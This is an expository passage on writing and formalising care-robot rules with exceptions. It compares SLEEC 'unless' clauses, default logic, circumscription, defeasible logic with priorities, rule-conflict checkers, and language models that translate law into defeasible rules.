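People disagree about what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues discuss the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". It clearly means that she attends if she isn't in Rome. Many people would also take it to mean that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but a speaker can add "though if she is in Rome she may join remotely" without contradiction. By the philosopher Paul Grice's test, anything a speaker can cancel this way is a suggestion and not part of the meaning. Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the logician W. V. Quine and define "A unless B" as "if not B, then A".

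The choice of reading determines whether an exception permits the robot to act or orders it to. Under the rule "keep off unless the resident asks for help", Quine's definition requires the robot to keep off if nobody asks, but leaves open what it must do if somebody does. The stronger reading also requires the robot to make contact when asked. These are the one-way and two-way versions of the formula for the six cases. SLEEC writers can avoid the question by adding "in which case" and a response, so that the sentence means "if not B then A, and if B then C".

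Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, would drop "unless" altogether. Inverardi had also worked on Troquard and colleagues' analysis. The objection is that in logic Quine's "unless" is the same as "or", and a chain of them has two readings that are not equivalent. If *p* means that the robot keeps off, *q* that the resident asks for help and *r* that the resident is not breathing, then "*p* unless *q* unless *r*" could be

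*p* ∨ *q* ∨ *r*  or  (*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ (*p* ∨ *r*)

In Fall, the robot makes contact, so *p* is false, *q* is true and *r* is false. The first formula is true, so the robot has kept the rule. The second is false, because it allows contact only when every exception holds at once. Assadi and Inverardi call this an inconsistency, but it looks more like an ambiguity that brackets would fix. They replace the formula with a chain of "if", "else if" and "else", which programmers can turn directly into code. In the example both papers use, about opening curtains, the chain gives the same results as Troquard and colleagues' version once somebody has asked for the curtains to be opened. Assadi and Inverardi also use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, for terms such as "dressed" and "highly distressed". This deals with vague words, as in the case of the tray that brushes a sleeve, but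 not with missing exceptions.

The curtain rule comes from Townsend and colleagues. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them, unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Troquard and colleagues translate this into ordinary propositional logic, which has only true-or-false statements and connectives such as ∧ and →. Let *a* mean that the user asks, *d* that the user is dressed and *h* that the user is highly distressed. Let *o*, *n* and *s* stand for the obligations to open the curtains, not to open them, and to say why. The rule becomes:

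(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

Each line of the translation repeats the earlier conditions, so the length grows roughly with the square of the number of exceptions. A rule with ten exceptions becomes eleven lines containing 76 conditions, far short of the 1,024 possible combinations of exceptions. But Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of such rules is *coNP-complete*, which means that no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large set. They recommend using standard solvers to work out the robot's obligations from the rules and its readings.

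The translation also affects what the robot does when it lacks information. In propositional logic, if the robot cannot tell whether the user is dressed, neither *d* nor ¬*d* is among its premises, so no obligation follows unless the user is highly distressed. Troquard and colleagues also write the rule as a logic program, where "not dressed" holds whenever the program cannot show that the user is dressed. In that version, a robot that cannot tell treats the user as undressed and keeps the curtains closed.

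For curtains, this is the more cautious mistake. For the touch rule it could be dangerous, because a robot that can't see a sleeping resident's chest would conclude that he isn't breathing and start chest compressions. The designer would have to require the robot to establish that he has stopped breathing.

### Five stages, and when to stop

Townsend and colleagues describe how a group that might include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers can arrive at SLEEC rules. Their example is a robot that helps someone dress at home.

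1. They choose the general principles that apply, such as privacy, autonomy and avoiding harm.
2. They find something concrete to stand for each principle, such as consent for autonomy, connect it to what the robot can do, and write simple first versions of the rules.
3. They look at each rule for concerns, meaning ways in which following it could damage one of the principles.
4. They decide which principle matters more where two conflict, and add an "unless" clause.
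5. They label the rule, rate how severely it affects each principle, and take it back to the third stage in case the new clause has caused a new concern.

The curtain rule began as an instruction to open the curtains when asked, which respects the user's autonomy. Somebody would then notice that the user may be undressed, and the group would add an exception for privacy. On the next round, they would see that refusing could badly upset the user, and add a second exception. Returning to the third stage is a strength because it makes the group look for harm that an exception could cause. The automatic amending loop that Sermanet and colleagues tested looked only for harm caused by following the rule.

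For the touch rule, the daughter and the others would start with avoiding harm and the robot's arm, and write "do not touch". If they then went through the principles one by one, they might think of Fall under autonomy and Road under avoiding harm, much as category names helped Bond and colleagues' participants recall more of their aims. The second stage also has a practical limit, because an exception is usable only if the robot can detect the condition it depends on. An exception for Collapse requires some way of telling whether a person is breathing.

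The group moves on to the next rule when nobody raises a further concern. This is a weak stopping point if the participants, like the students Bond and colleagues studied, fail to recall much of what matters to them. They may have run out of ideas before the rule is complete.

Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can be sure of having found every defeater. They suggest stopping when more work would not increase confidence, but people can be confident in an incomplete list. Their own final curtain rule omits an exception they mention, that the robot could open the curtains for an undressed user at night if the lights were off. In Feng and colleagues' version of the process, participants stop when they have dealt with the faults and consider the rules comprehensive, which took them one to three rounds. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria as an open problem.

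A better check would be to have two groups list the exceptions separately and then compare their lists. Suppose the first group finds twelve exceptions to the touch rule, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's exceptions, so it presumably found about half of all the exceptions, which makes the total about twenty. Together the groups found sixteen, so about four are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is likely to be too low here, because both groups will think of the obvious exceptions and miss the same strange ones, but it is more informative than no estimate.

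### Checking the rules against one another

People who write rules one at a time can easily write two that clash. Software can find many such faults, and Calinescu and colleagues show how with ALMI, a prototype robot for a home user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps with cooking and can call for emergency support. Two of its rules are:

- when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes
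- when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes

Suppose someone falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off. The first rule requires a call that the second forbids. Calinescu and colleagues list the ban as four minutes in their table of rules but treat it as three in their discussion, where they say the rules clash if the alarm sounds within three minutes of the fall. Neither figure supports that three-minute window. If the ban ends *T* minutes after the fall and the alarm sounds at minute *s*, the robot has until minute *s* + 2 to call. The rules conflict only if that deadline comes before the ban ends, so *s* must be less than about *T* − 2.

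| Length of the ban | Alarms that make it impossible to obey both rules |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes, as in the table of rules | Those in the first 2 minutes after the fall |
| 3 minutes, as in the discussion | Those in the first minute |
| 1 minute, as in the revised rule | None |

The rules conflict whichever figure is used, and the proposed repair, cutting the ban to one minute, removes the conflict in both cases. But if the alarm sounds just after the fall, the robot still has to wait up to a minute before calling for help to a burning house. And if there is no fire, the robot may call for help despite the person's refusal after only a minute. The more natural solution is to say that fire overrides a refusal. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm higher priority in their description of the finished robot, but neither written rule states this.

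The other fault in the fall rule is closer to the daughter's problem. An unconscious person can't assent, so the condition "does not assent" is true and the robot must not call for help. The rule's writers meant to respect people like the man in Refusal, but their wording also covers the resident in Collapse. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot could never call for an unresponsive person. According to the table, the ban would lapse after four minutes, but even then nothing would require a call. Their revised rule bans the call only if the person does not assent and is responsive. The robot therefore needs to be able to tell whether a person is responsive, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

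The software found this fault because somebody had told it what the robot is for. Feng and colleagues define five kinds of fault. A rule may conflict with other rules whenever it applies, conflict with them only in certain situations, or be redundant. The rules together may be *insufficient*, allowing something on a list of concerns, or *over-restrictive*, preventing something on a list of purposes. A program can find the first three by comparing the rules with one another, but people must write the lists needed to find the last two. If nobody had thought of calling help for an unresponsive person as one of ALMI's purposes, the rules would have passed the check for over-restrictiveness. With the checker, people have to remember the purposes instead of the exceptions, which may well be easier.

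A program that checks rules for conflicts can miss even a plain one if it has no information about how the actions are related. Feng and colleagues give a robot two rules for when its battery is low, one to mute notifications and one to send the user a warning. It cannot do both, but earlier checkers treated the two actions as unrelated names and found no conflict. They would also miss the conflict between "do not touch" and "help the resident up" until somebody added that helping someone up involves touching them. Feng and colleagues have a language model suggest such connections, filter out suggestions that contradict one another, and ask people to confirm the rest.

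The checkers find faults in rules that specialists write. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which eight specialists from fields such as law, medicine, ethics and engineering wrote 233 rules from descriptions of what various systems could do. The software found 40 faults. The participants had trouble with the rule language and often had to guess why the software had rejected a rule. Kolyakov and colleagues then improved the tool and tested it with four practitioners, all of whom understood and fixed faults faster with the new version. It helped less with insufficient rules, and was little better than reading the whole set when it pointed to more than four rules that might need changing.

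A language model can also help people repair conflicts. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) reports a test in which two small groups of specialists had 25 minutes to fix deliberate faults in sets of rules. Each group fixed all four faults with a model that explained them and suggested repairs, but only two without it. Two groups are too few to show much, and both used the model first, so tiredness may have affected the second task.

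These trials counted faults that were already in the rules or that the researchers had planted. Kolyakov and colleagues report no measure of how many exceptions their eight specialists missed, so the 233 rules could be free of conflicts and still leave a resident on the floor. Researchers could test for missed exceptions by holding back some real incidents from a care home's accident book until the specialists had declared their rules finished, then counting how many the rules would have handled badly.

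## Default logic: the rule holds until an exception is shown

A robot that works from a single formula has to rule out every exception before it can draw a conclusion, and people seldom have enough information to do that. Antoniou (1998), in *A tutorial on default reasoning*, imagines someone who usually takes the bus to work. If the rule were "take the bus unless there is a strike, or I am late, or the streets are icy", this person would have to ring news agencies and check the weather every morning, and could lose their job for arriving so late. In practice they walk to the stop and change their plan only if a notice there announces a strike. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter designed *default logic* for this kind of reasoning, and *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) describes its conclusions as beliefs that later observations may modify or reject.

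### The three parts of a default

A default has a precondition, a justification and a conclusion:

precondition : justification / conclusion

The robot must know the precondition. The justification only has to be consistent with what the robot knows, meaning that the robot cannot derive its negation. If both hold, the robot draws the conclusion. Let *near* mean that a person is within the robot's reach, and *forbidden* that the robot must not touch them. The touch rule becomes:

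*near* : *forbidden* / *forbidden*

If someone is within reach and nothing shows that contact is allowed, the rule lets us conclude that contact is forbidden. The justification and the conclusion are the same, so this is a *normal* default.

Some defaults describe what usually happens, as in the bus example. Others, which Antoniou calls no-risk reasoning, guard against the worse of two mistakes. Courts presume that an accused person is innocent, even if most accused people are guilty, because convicting an innocent person would be a disaster. The touch rule is presumably the second kind, though its caution only makes sense where unwanted contact is the worse mistake, which it isn't in Road.

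### Conclusions that support themselves

Whether one default applies can depend on what the others have concluded, so Reiter defined the conclusions all together. An *extension* is a set of statements that reproduces itself when one applies the defaults to it. In the form given in *Reiter’s logic for default reasoning*, a set *E* is an extension if *E* = Γ(*E*), where Γ(*S*) is the smallest set that contains

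- all the known facts
- everything that follows from its own members by ordinary logic
- the conclusion of every default whose precondition is in Γ(*S*) and whose justification is consistent with *S*.

In effect, one guesses the final set of conclusions, rebuilds it from the facts, and checks that the result matches the guess.

In Passer-by, the robot knows only *near*. If the guess is {*near*, *forbidden*}, nothing in it contradicts the default's justification, so the default adds *forbidden* to *near*, and the result matches the guess. If the guess is {*near*}, the default still adds *forbidden*, so the result does not match. The first set is the only extension, and contact is forbidden.

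Now the designer adds an exception as an ordinary formula, *emergency* → ¬*forbidden*. In Road the robot knows *near* and *emergency*, so ordinary logic gives ¬*forbidden*. The justification of the touch rule then fails, and the robot may act. The new fact has removed the old conclusion without any change to the touch rule.

Writing the exception this way has an odd side effect in Passer-by. The robot concludes *forbidden*, and from that and the formula it follows by ordinary logic that ¬*emergency*. The robot had no sign of an emergency, and now it believes that there is none. If it then told a nurse that the resident was well, it would be making a false statement based on an assumption made for convenience.

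### When the exception is a default too

Emergencies have exceptions of their own, such as an order against resuscitation, so the designer may prefer to write the emergency rule as a second default:

*emergency* : ¬*forbidden* / ¬*forbidden*

In Road both preconditions hold, and the two rules pull in opposite directions. Each row of the table tests one guess.

| Guess | Touch rule | Emergency rule | Is it an extension? |
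|---|---|---|---|
| *near*, *emergency*, *forbidden* | Applies | Justification fails | Yes |
| *near*, *emergency*, ¬*forbidden* | Justification fails | Applies | Yes |
| *near*, *emergency* | Applies | Applies | No, the result contradicts itself |

There are two extensions, one that forbids contact and one that allows it. Reiter's definition does not give the emergency rule priority for being more specific. Adding more exceptions in the same form would not settle the conflict either. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses Witold Łukaszewicz's variant of default logic, in which a conclusion that holds in at least one extension still does when more defaults are added. Antoniou reports that the variant agrees with Reiter's original when every default is normal. So however many normal defaults about cars and falls the designer adds, "do not touch" will still hold in at least one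 extension in Road.

The repair is to name the emergency in the justification of the touch rule:

*near* : *forbidden* ∧ ¬*emergency* / *forbidden*

In Road the robot knows that there is an emergency, so this default no longer applies and only the extension that allows contact remains. In Passer-by the default still applies, and the robot does not have to establish that the visitor is well, as it would have to if the designer had put ¬*emergency* in the precondition. Writing both rules as defaults also stops the robot from concluding that there is no emergency.

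*Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, uses the notation "H if B, unless E". This looks like a SLEEC rule, but E blocks the rule only if the prover can derive E.

Fall and Refusal need the same treatment. If the designer adds a default that allows contact with anyone who has fallen, the touch rule has to name falls, and the new default has to name refusals. Refusal then goes wrong in an unexpected way. The touch rule does not apply because the man has fallen, and the fall rule does not apply because he refuses, so the extension contains no verdict at all. A robot that treats whatever is not forbidden as allowed would pick him up. Four defaults are needed:

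1. *near* : *forbidden* ∧ ¬*emergency* ∧ ¬*fallen* / *forbidden*
2. *emergency* : ¬*forbidden* / ¬*forbidden*
3. *fallen* : ¬*forbidden* ∧ ¬*refuses* / ¬*forbidden*
4. *refuses* : *forbidden* ∧ ¬*emergency* / *forbidden*

| Case | What the robot knows | Defaults that apply | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | *near* | 1 | Forbidden |
| Road | *near*, *emergency* | 2 | Allowed |
| Fall | *near*, *fallen* | 3 | Allowed |
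| Collapse | *near*, *fallen*, *emergency* | 2 and 3 | Allowed |
| Refusal | *near*, *fallen*, *refuses* | 4 | Forbidden |
| False claim | *near* | 1 | Forbidden |

The False claim case comes out right, as it does with the single formula, because a visitor's word is given no weight. The resident who falls, refuses help and then stops breathing gets first aid because the fourth default mentions emergencies. If the designer had left that out, there would again be two extensions. That would at least show that there is a question to ask the family, as the later form of ripple-down rules does.

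Naming exceptions in the justification can leave a set of defaults with no extension. Reiter proved that a set of normal defaults always has at least one, but the repaired rules are no longer all normal. Suppose three residents ring at once, and the robot's defaults are to go to Ann unless it is going to Bill, to Bill unless it is going to Carol, and to Carol unless it is going to Ann. If the guess includes only Ann, nothing rules out Bill, so the rebuilt set includes him too, and the guess fails. Guessing only Bill or only Carol fails in the same way, and no other guess works. Reiter's logic therefore gives no extension, while Łukaszewicz's gives three, one for each resident.

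### What counts as missing information

Default logic determines what the robot should conclude when it lacks information about an exception, but somebody still has to name the exception. The designer listed emergencies, falls and refusals one by one. If nobody has specified that choking is an emergency, the robot will follow its defaults correctly and conclude that it must not touch a choking resident.

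The robot also applies the touch rule whether it has looked for an emergency and found none or has a napkin over its camera, because in both cases it knows of no emergency. The designer can add a default for a covered camera, but has to think of that exception too.

Default logic can also lead to wrong conclusions when information is partial. Antoniou describes an example by David Poole in which each of a robot's two arms is usable unless it is broken, and the robot knows that one arm is broken but not which. Reiter's logic yields the conclusion that both arms are usable, because nothing shows which one is broken. Similarly, if a shared call button in the care home signaled that one of two residents was having an emergency, but not which, the robot would conclude that it must not touch either of them.

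Torsten Schaub's *constrained default logic* prevents this by requiring all the assumptions behind an extension to be consistent with one another. It gives two extensions, each forbidding contact with one resident and leaving contact with the other open, which would at least give the designer a reason to have the robot check on both. But the requirement can be too strict. A traveller who knows nothing about the weather can sensibly pack a sweater in case it is bad and a swimsuit in case it is good, even though the two assumptions contradict each other. Antoniou thinks no single default logic is correct and the choice should depend on the problem.

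### Cautious and bold readings

When there are several extensions, a *cautious* (or sceptical) reasoner accepts only what holds in all of them, while a *bold* (or credulous) reasoner accepts anything that holds in at least one. Antoniou recommends cautious reasoning to someone who needs definite advice on whether a regulation applies, and bold reasoning to a lawyer preparing a case, who only needs to know whether a claim can be argued.

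With the two unrepaired defaults, the cautious reading of Road does not settle whether the robot may touch the resident, and the bold reading supports both answers. If the designer lets the robot touch someone only when every extension allows it, the robot stands still while the car arrives. If the robot must keep off only when every extension forbids contact, it pulls the resident back. Both policies use the cautious reading, so "cautious" describes how the robot reasons and does not guarantee a safe result.

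A mathematician can add a proved lemma to the premises without changing what follows from them, but in default logic, adding a cautious conclusion, one that holds in every extension, can change the answer. David Makinson showed this with two defaults. The first has no precondition and concludes *a* if *a* is consistent. The second concludes ¬*a* if the reasoner knows *a* ∨ *b* and ¬*a* is consistent. The only extension contains *a*, and therefore also *a* ∨ *b*. Adding *a* ∨ *b* as a fact lets the second default apply first, which produces a new extension containing ¬*a*, so *a* no longer holds in every extension. Schaub's remedy is to store the lemma as another default that includes the assumptions used to derive it.

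### How hard the computation is

Each default may or may not contribute to an extension, so each added default can double the number of combinations to test, as each added condition did in the single formula. Each test also requires a consistency check, which can itself be slow.

In 1992, Georg Gottlob classified the difficulty of reasoning with defaults in propositional logic, where statements are simply true or false. Deciding whether an extension exists, or whether a conclusion holds in at least one extension, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Deciding whether a conclusion holds in every extension is Π₂ᵖ-complete. These problems are thought to be harder than the coNP-complete problem that Troquard and colleagues found for SLEEC rules. Even a computer that could instantly answer any question about consistency would, as far as anyone knows, still face an exponential search in the worst case. For defaults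 in full first-order logic, which can refer to unlimited numbers of individuals, no program can always give the answer.

A care home has a limited number of residents, so a designer can write out the defaults for each one. If the facts and conclusions are simple statements or their negations, as in the four defaults above, checking consistency is quick and the problem becomes easier, though it is still hard in the worst case. Computing time is therefore unlikely to stop anyone from using default logic for the touch rule.

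### Assuming as little abnormality as possible

McCarthy's method of *circumscription* turns his assumption that nothing abnormal is going on into a calculation. The designer writes ordinary formulas and adds a condition, *ab*, for "abnormal":

*near* ∧ ¬*ab* → *forbidden*

*emergency* → ¬*forbidden*

One then considers every situation compatible with the known facts and discards any for which another compatible situation has a smaller set of abnormal cases. A conclusion follows if it is true in all the remaining situations. In Passer-by, *ab* is false in all of them, so contact is forbidden. In Road, the second formula allows contact, which is possible only if *ab* is true, so the case is abnormal and the first formula has no effect.

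If the designer later learns about choking, they can add one line, *choking* → ¬*forbidden*, without changing the first formula. This addresses Gordon's complaint that merged rules have to be taken apart whenever an exception changes. *Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) applies a similar idea to school admissions. A student gets a place if they meet the requirement and no exception holds, and each exception is written as a separate clause. One exception covers students from non-bilingual schools who want to join a bilingual section but cannot show that they know enough English. The software builds the test for "no exception" from whatever exception clauses exist.

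Circumscription also does better with the shared call button. Assuming as few abnormalities as the facts allow leaves one abnormal resident, who could be either, so the robot cannot conclude that it must keep off the first or that it must keep off the second. But the side effect from Passer-by returns, since assuming that nothing is abnormal again implies that there is no emergency. The tie in Road also returns if the emergency rule has its own abnormality condition, because either rule could then be the one that fails, and neither possibility has fewer abnormalities than the other. The designer can break the tie by again adding a line, this time stating that an emergency makes the touch rule abnormal.

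The two methods imply different ideas of what an exception is. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) compares four formalisms on this point. One is the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything a database does not list as false. Another is *autoepistemic logic*, whose rules can refer to the reasoner's own beliefs, as in "if someone is near and I do not believe that contact is allowed, then it is forbidden".

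| Formalism | What an exception is | Where exceptions come from | Does the model mark them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | It has no notion of one | The limits of knowledge | Not applicable |
| Circumscription | An abnormal individual | The way the world is | Yes |
| Default logic | An individual that meets the precondition but not the justification | The limits of knowledge | No |
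| Autoepistemic logic | An individual about whom the reasoner already believes the opposite | The limits of knowledge | No |

The last column matters most to a designer. With circumscription, the designer can search a month of the robot's records for every case marked abnormal and show the list to the daughter. With default logic, the designer has to go through the rules and find each person who met a precondition but not the justification. The comparison is based on conceptual analysis, and Sacco and colleagues did not test whether it helps anyone choose a formalism. They also define an exception as an individual, which works better for penguins than for residents. The man in Refusal is an exception only while he is on the floor, so the designer would have to apply *ab* to encounters rather than people.

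### Defaults in tax law

Default logic has found its clearest practical use in statutes. Lawsky (2017) argues in *A Logic for Statutes* that reasoning from statutory rules is defeasible even when lawyers agree on what every word means. Her main example is the American rule on deducting interest payments from taxable income, which Andreas and Inari summarise in *Default logic* in three steps: interest is deductible, personal interest is not, but personal interest on a loan to buy a home is deductible for up to $1 million of debt. The touch rule has the same structure: a general ban, an exception for residents who have fallen, and an exception to that exception for those who refuse help.

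Lawsky uses a version of default logic that ranks the rules, so that the interest rules give a single answer. She thinks it follows the structure of a statute in a way that standard logic does not, and that it forces people to state which rules outrank others. She also expects it to help drafters find errors and ambiguities.

Andreas and Inari, who work on software for legal rules, are not convinced that the logic adds much. A programmer can put the three interest rules in an ordinary chain of "if" and "else", starting with the most specific, and get the same results. Lawsky accepts that default logic can be translated into standard logic. Meng, a contributor to the same notes, thinks the real benefit lies in handling unknown values and ranking rules that conflict. A taxpayer who does not mention special circumstances still gets a decision based on the tax office's assumptions, and can contest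 it later. A chain of "if" and "else" often makes such assumptions implicitly, because the final "else" usually runs whenever the earlier tests fail, including when a sensor has returned nothing. Writing the assumption as a default at least makes it visible to a reviewer.

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language built on ranked default logic. Its example is Section 121 of the US tax code, which covers the profit from selling one's home. The first paragraph exempts the profit if the seller has owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the exemption at $250,000, another raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and another withdraws the exemption from anyone who has used it in the past two years. Someone who stopped after the first paragraph could get the wrong answer. Most programming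 languages expect the special cases first, but a Catala programmer can follow the order of the law, so that a lawyer can check the code against the text.

Merigoux and colleagues proved that the core steps of translating Catala into an executable program are correct. While coding the French rules on family benefits, they also found a bug in the government's official software. The proof covers only the translation, so it would not reveal that a programmer had misread the law or that the legislature had forgotten a case, just as a verified touch rule can still leave a resident in the road. Catala is also meant for parts of the law that need little human judgement, such as taxes and pensions, whereas deciding whether a man on the floor is refusing help or only complaining about the carpet does need judgement.

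When two exceptions of equal rank apply at once, Catala reports a conflict and does not choose between them. *CUTECat* (2024), on a tool for testing Catala programs, gives the example of a 20 per cent tax with separate exceptions for large households and low-income households, where one household can qualify for both. An error message is reasonable in a benefits office, where an official can look into the case. A robot beside a moving car cannot avoid deciding in this way, because standing still is also a decision.

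### Whether people reason by default

Elio and Pelletier tested how closely people's conclusions match those that designers of default logics expect. In the problem about medical journals, the conclusions often differed.

In a second experiment, 64 people received problems with an exception inside an exception. In one problem, most conifers have bitter sap, but most species in the pine family have sweet sap, except for one whose sap is bitter. Participants had to say what to expect of another species in the pine family and of another family of conifers. The expected answers were sweet and bitter, respectively. The robot's rule has the same structure. It must not touch residents, except those who have fallen, unless a fallen resident refuses help. The corresponding questions are whether the robot may help other residents who have fallen and whether it must still avoid touching residents who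 have not.

Between 41 and 72 per cent of participants gave the expected answer, depending on the version of the problem. The other choices were the opposite answer and "can't tell". For trees and snakes, about 70 per cent expected the exceptional group to follow its own rule. For human-made things, such as cigarette taxes and medieval instruments, the figure was 69 per cent when the problem did not include the number of kinds, and 47 or 41 per cent when it did. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people expect less regularity in human-made classes, and that the numbers may have prompted them to think about this. They could not explain all the differences between versions.

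They also argue that people's answers should help to decide what a default logic ought to conclude, since these problems, unlike deductive ones, have no independently correct answer. The designer of a care robot has a more immediate reason to care about people's answers. People write the rules of a care home, and other people approve them. If a relative approves the rule "help residents who have fallen, but not those who refuse" but draws a different conclusion from it than the robot does about the next resident on the floor, she has not approved what the robot will do.

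## Deciding which rule prevails when two conflict

With default logic, the designer had to rewrite the touch rule to mention emergencies and falls, because otherwise neither the rule nor its exceptions would have prevailed. Two other methods leave each rule as stated and record separately which one prevails. The philosopher Donald Nute devised *defeasible logic* in the 1980s, and Guido Governatori and others have since applied it to law. Engineers working on self-driving cars developed *rulebooks*, which rank rules by importance and favour the action that breaks the least important ones. Both methods use a stated order, or *priority*, to settle conflicts between rules, including some that nobody had in mind when choosing the order.

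### Rules that can beat other rules

*Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) lists five ingredients of a theory in defeasible logic:

- *facts*, which the reasoner takes as given, such as that a person is within reach
- *strict rules*, which hold without exception, such as "anyone who is choking is in danger"
- *defeasible rules*, which hold unless contrary evidence gets in the way
- *defeaters*, which can block a conclusion but never support one
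- a *superiority relation*, which states, for pairs of rules with opposite conclusions, which rule beats the other.

Philosophers use "defeater" for any condition that sets a rule aside, but in this logic it means a special kind of rule. A version for law, *defeasible deontic logic*, also marks what a rule's conclusion demands. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) write [O] for an obligation, [F] for a prohibition and [P] for a permission. Four defeasible rules are enough for the care home:

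- the touch rule: *near* ⇒ [F] *touch*
- the danger rule: *danger* ⇒ [O] *touch*
- the request rule: *asks* ⇒ [O] *touch*
- the refusal rule: *refuses* ⇒ [F] *touch*

Here *danger* means that someone within reach will probably die or be seriously injured unless the robot takes hold of them. The designer ranks the danger and request rules above the touch rule. Suppose the designer also believes that people should always be able to say no, and ranks the refusal rule above the danger and request rules.

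A conclusion stands if it passes a test with two parts:

1. At least one rule for the conclusion applies, which means that the reasoner has established its premises.
2. Every rule for the opposite conclusion either does not apply or loses to an applicable rule for the conclusion.

Facts and strict rules can also prove something outright, and then no defeasible rule can overturn it.

In Road, the danger rule supports contact, and it applies because the car is coming. Two rules oppose contact. The refusal rule does not apply, since nobody has refused. The touch rule applies, but the danger rule overrides it. The robot must therefore hold the resident back.

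| Case | Rules that apply | Outcome of the conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Touch | No opposition | Do not touch |
| Road | Touch, danger | Danger beats touch | Touch |
| Fall | Touch, request | Request beats touch | Touch |
| Collapse | Touch, danger | Danger beats touch | Touch |
| Refusal | Touch, refusal | No opposition | Do not touch |
| False claim | Touch | No opposition | Do not touch |

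All six verdicts are right, and the touch rule still reads as the daughter said it. As with circumscription, the designer can add choking later in one line, here a strict rule that choking is a danger. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) points out that the logic can represent exceptions to exceptions in the same way, to any depth. A chain of "unless" clauses in a SLEEC rule could be grouped in two ways, but that ambiguity doesn't arise here because each priority names the two rules it concerns.

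### When neither side wins

If the designer had forgotten to rank the danger rule above the touch rule, neither conclusion would pass the test in Road, because each side would have an applicable rule that the other could not defeat. Default logic would give two extensions, whereas defeasible logic would give no conclusion. With no conclusion, the robot would probably stand still unless the designer had specified what it should do in such cases.

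Sometimes the designer wants the rules to reach no verdict. Suppose a woman who has fallen asks for help, but her leg is bent at an odd angle. The designer could add a defeater that counts a suspected fracture against contact. It would block the request rule, so the robot would no longer have to lift her. But a defeater supports no conclusion of its own, and the touch rule cannot beat the request rule, so the robot would not have to keep away either. The designer could have the robot call a nurse whenever neither rule prevails. The danger rule would have to rank above the defeater, or a suspected fracture would stop the robot from pulling her out of the road.

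Rules can also prevail together when none of them would prevail alone. *Annotated Defeasible Logic* (2017) gives an abstract example that can be applied to the robot. Suppose a nurse's instruction to lift someone beats a ban on lifting people with suspected fractures, and the resident's request to be lifted beats the touch rule. The instruction isn't ranked against the touch rule, and the request isn't ranked against the fracture ban. If the nurse and the resident both want the robot to lift, neither the instruction nor the request beats both opposing rules, but together they do, which is all the test requires. A designer who wanted a single rule to beat all the opposing rules would need a different variant of the logic.

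According to *Representation results for defeasible logic*, a strict rule behaves like a defeasible one when its premises are only presumed, and it does not automatically prevail. Suppose a strict rule bans chest compressions for anyone with a do-not-resuscitate order, and a robot finds a man on the floor. If the robot only presumes, from a blurred view of his face, that he is a resident with such an order, the ban does not automatically override the first-aid rule. A designer who wants the ban to prevail in that case must give it priority explicitly.

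### The more specific rule

A natural shortcut is to let the more specific rule win, as in Holton's first account of how one rule supersedes another. A rule about penguins is more specific than a rule about birds because all penguins are birds but not all birds are penguins. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* shows how to fit this shortcut into defeasible logic. In an inheritance network, a diagram that links classes such as penguins and birds, one can derive an order between rules from the diagram's shape and use it as the superiority relation.

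Specificity decides which rule prevails in Road without any help from the designer. Anyone the robot could pull out of danger is within its reach, but most people within its reach are in no danger, so the danger rule is more specific than the touch rule. The request rule is also more specific than the touch rule if the person asking is nearby.

The principle that the more specific rule prevails cannot rank the danger rule against the refusal rule. The resident in Road is in danger but has not refused help, while the man in Refusal has refused help but is not in danger, so neither rule's conditions include the other's. The designer could write a more specific fifth rule for people who are in danger and refuse help, but would first have to decide what it should say, which is the question the principle was supposed to answer.

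Choosing the more specific rule can also give the wrong result. If an English school wrote a policy allowing teachers to use force on pupils who swear in assembly, the policy would be more specific than the legal ban on force as punishment, and so would prevail if specificity were the only test. Lawyers avoid this by also holding that a higher authority's rule beats a lower one's. Anybody can make a rule more specific by adding a condition, so a designer who relies on specificity should also check who wrote the rule.

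### Asking a language model to write the rules

Writing such rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law a day. They tested whether language models could do the work, using 22 short passages from the Australian code that governs how telephone companies handle complaints. They compared the models' rules with 52 rules that experts had written for the same text. A model's rule counted as a full match if its premises and conclusion meant the same as those of an expert's rule.

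| Model and method | Rules written | Full matches | Share of the model's rules that matched | Share of the experts' rules found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, one passage at a time | 47 | 32 | 68% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, after extra training on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

Even the best methods missed nearly a third of the experts' rules, though every term the models labelled as an obligation, permission or prohibition had the right label. An earlier system without language models matched 24 of 36 rules, but its developers counted the experts' rules differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

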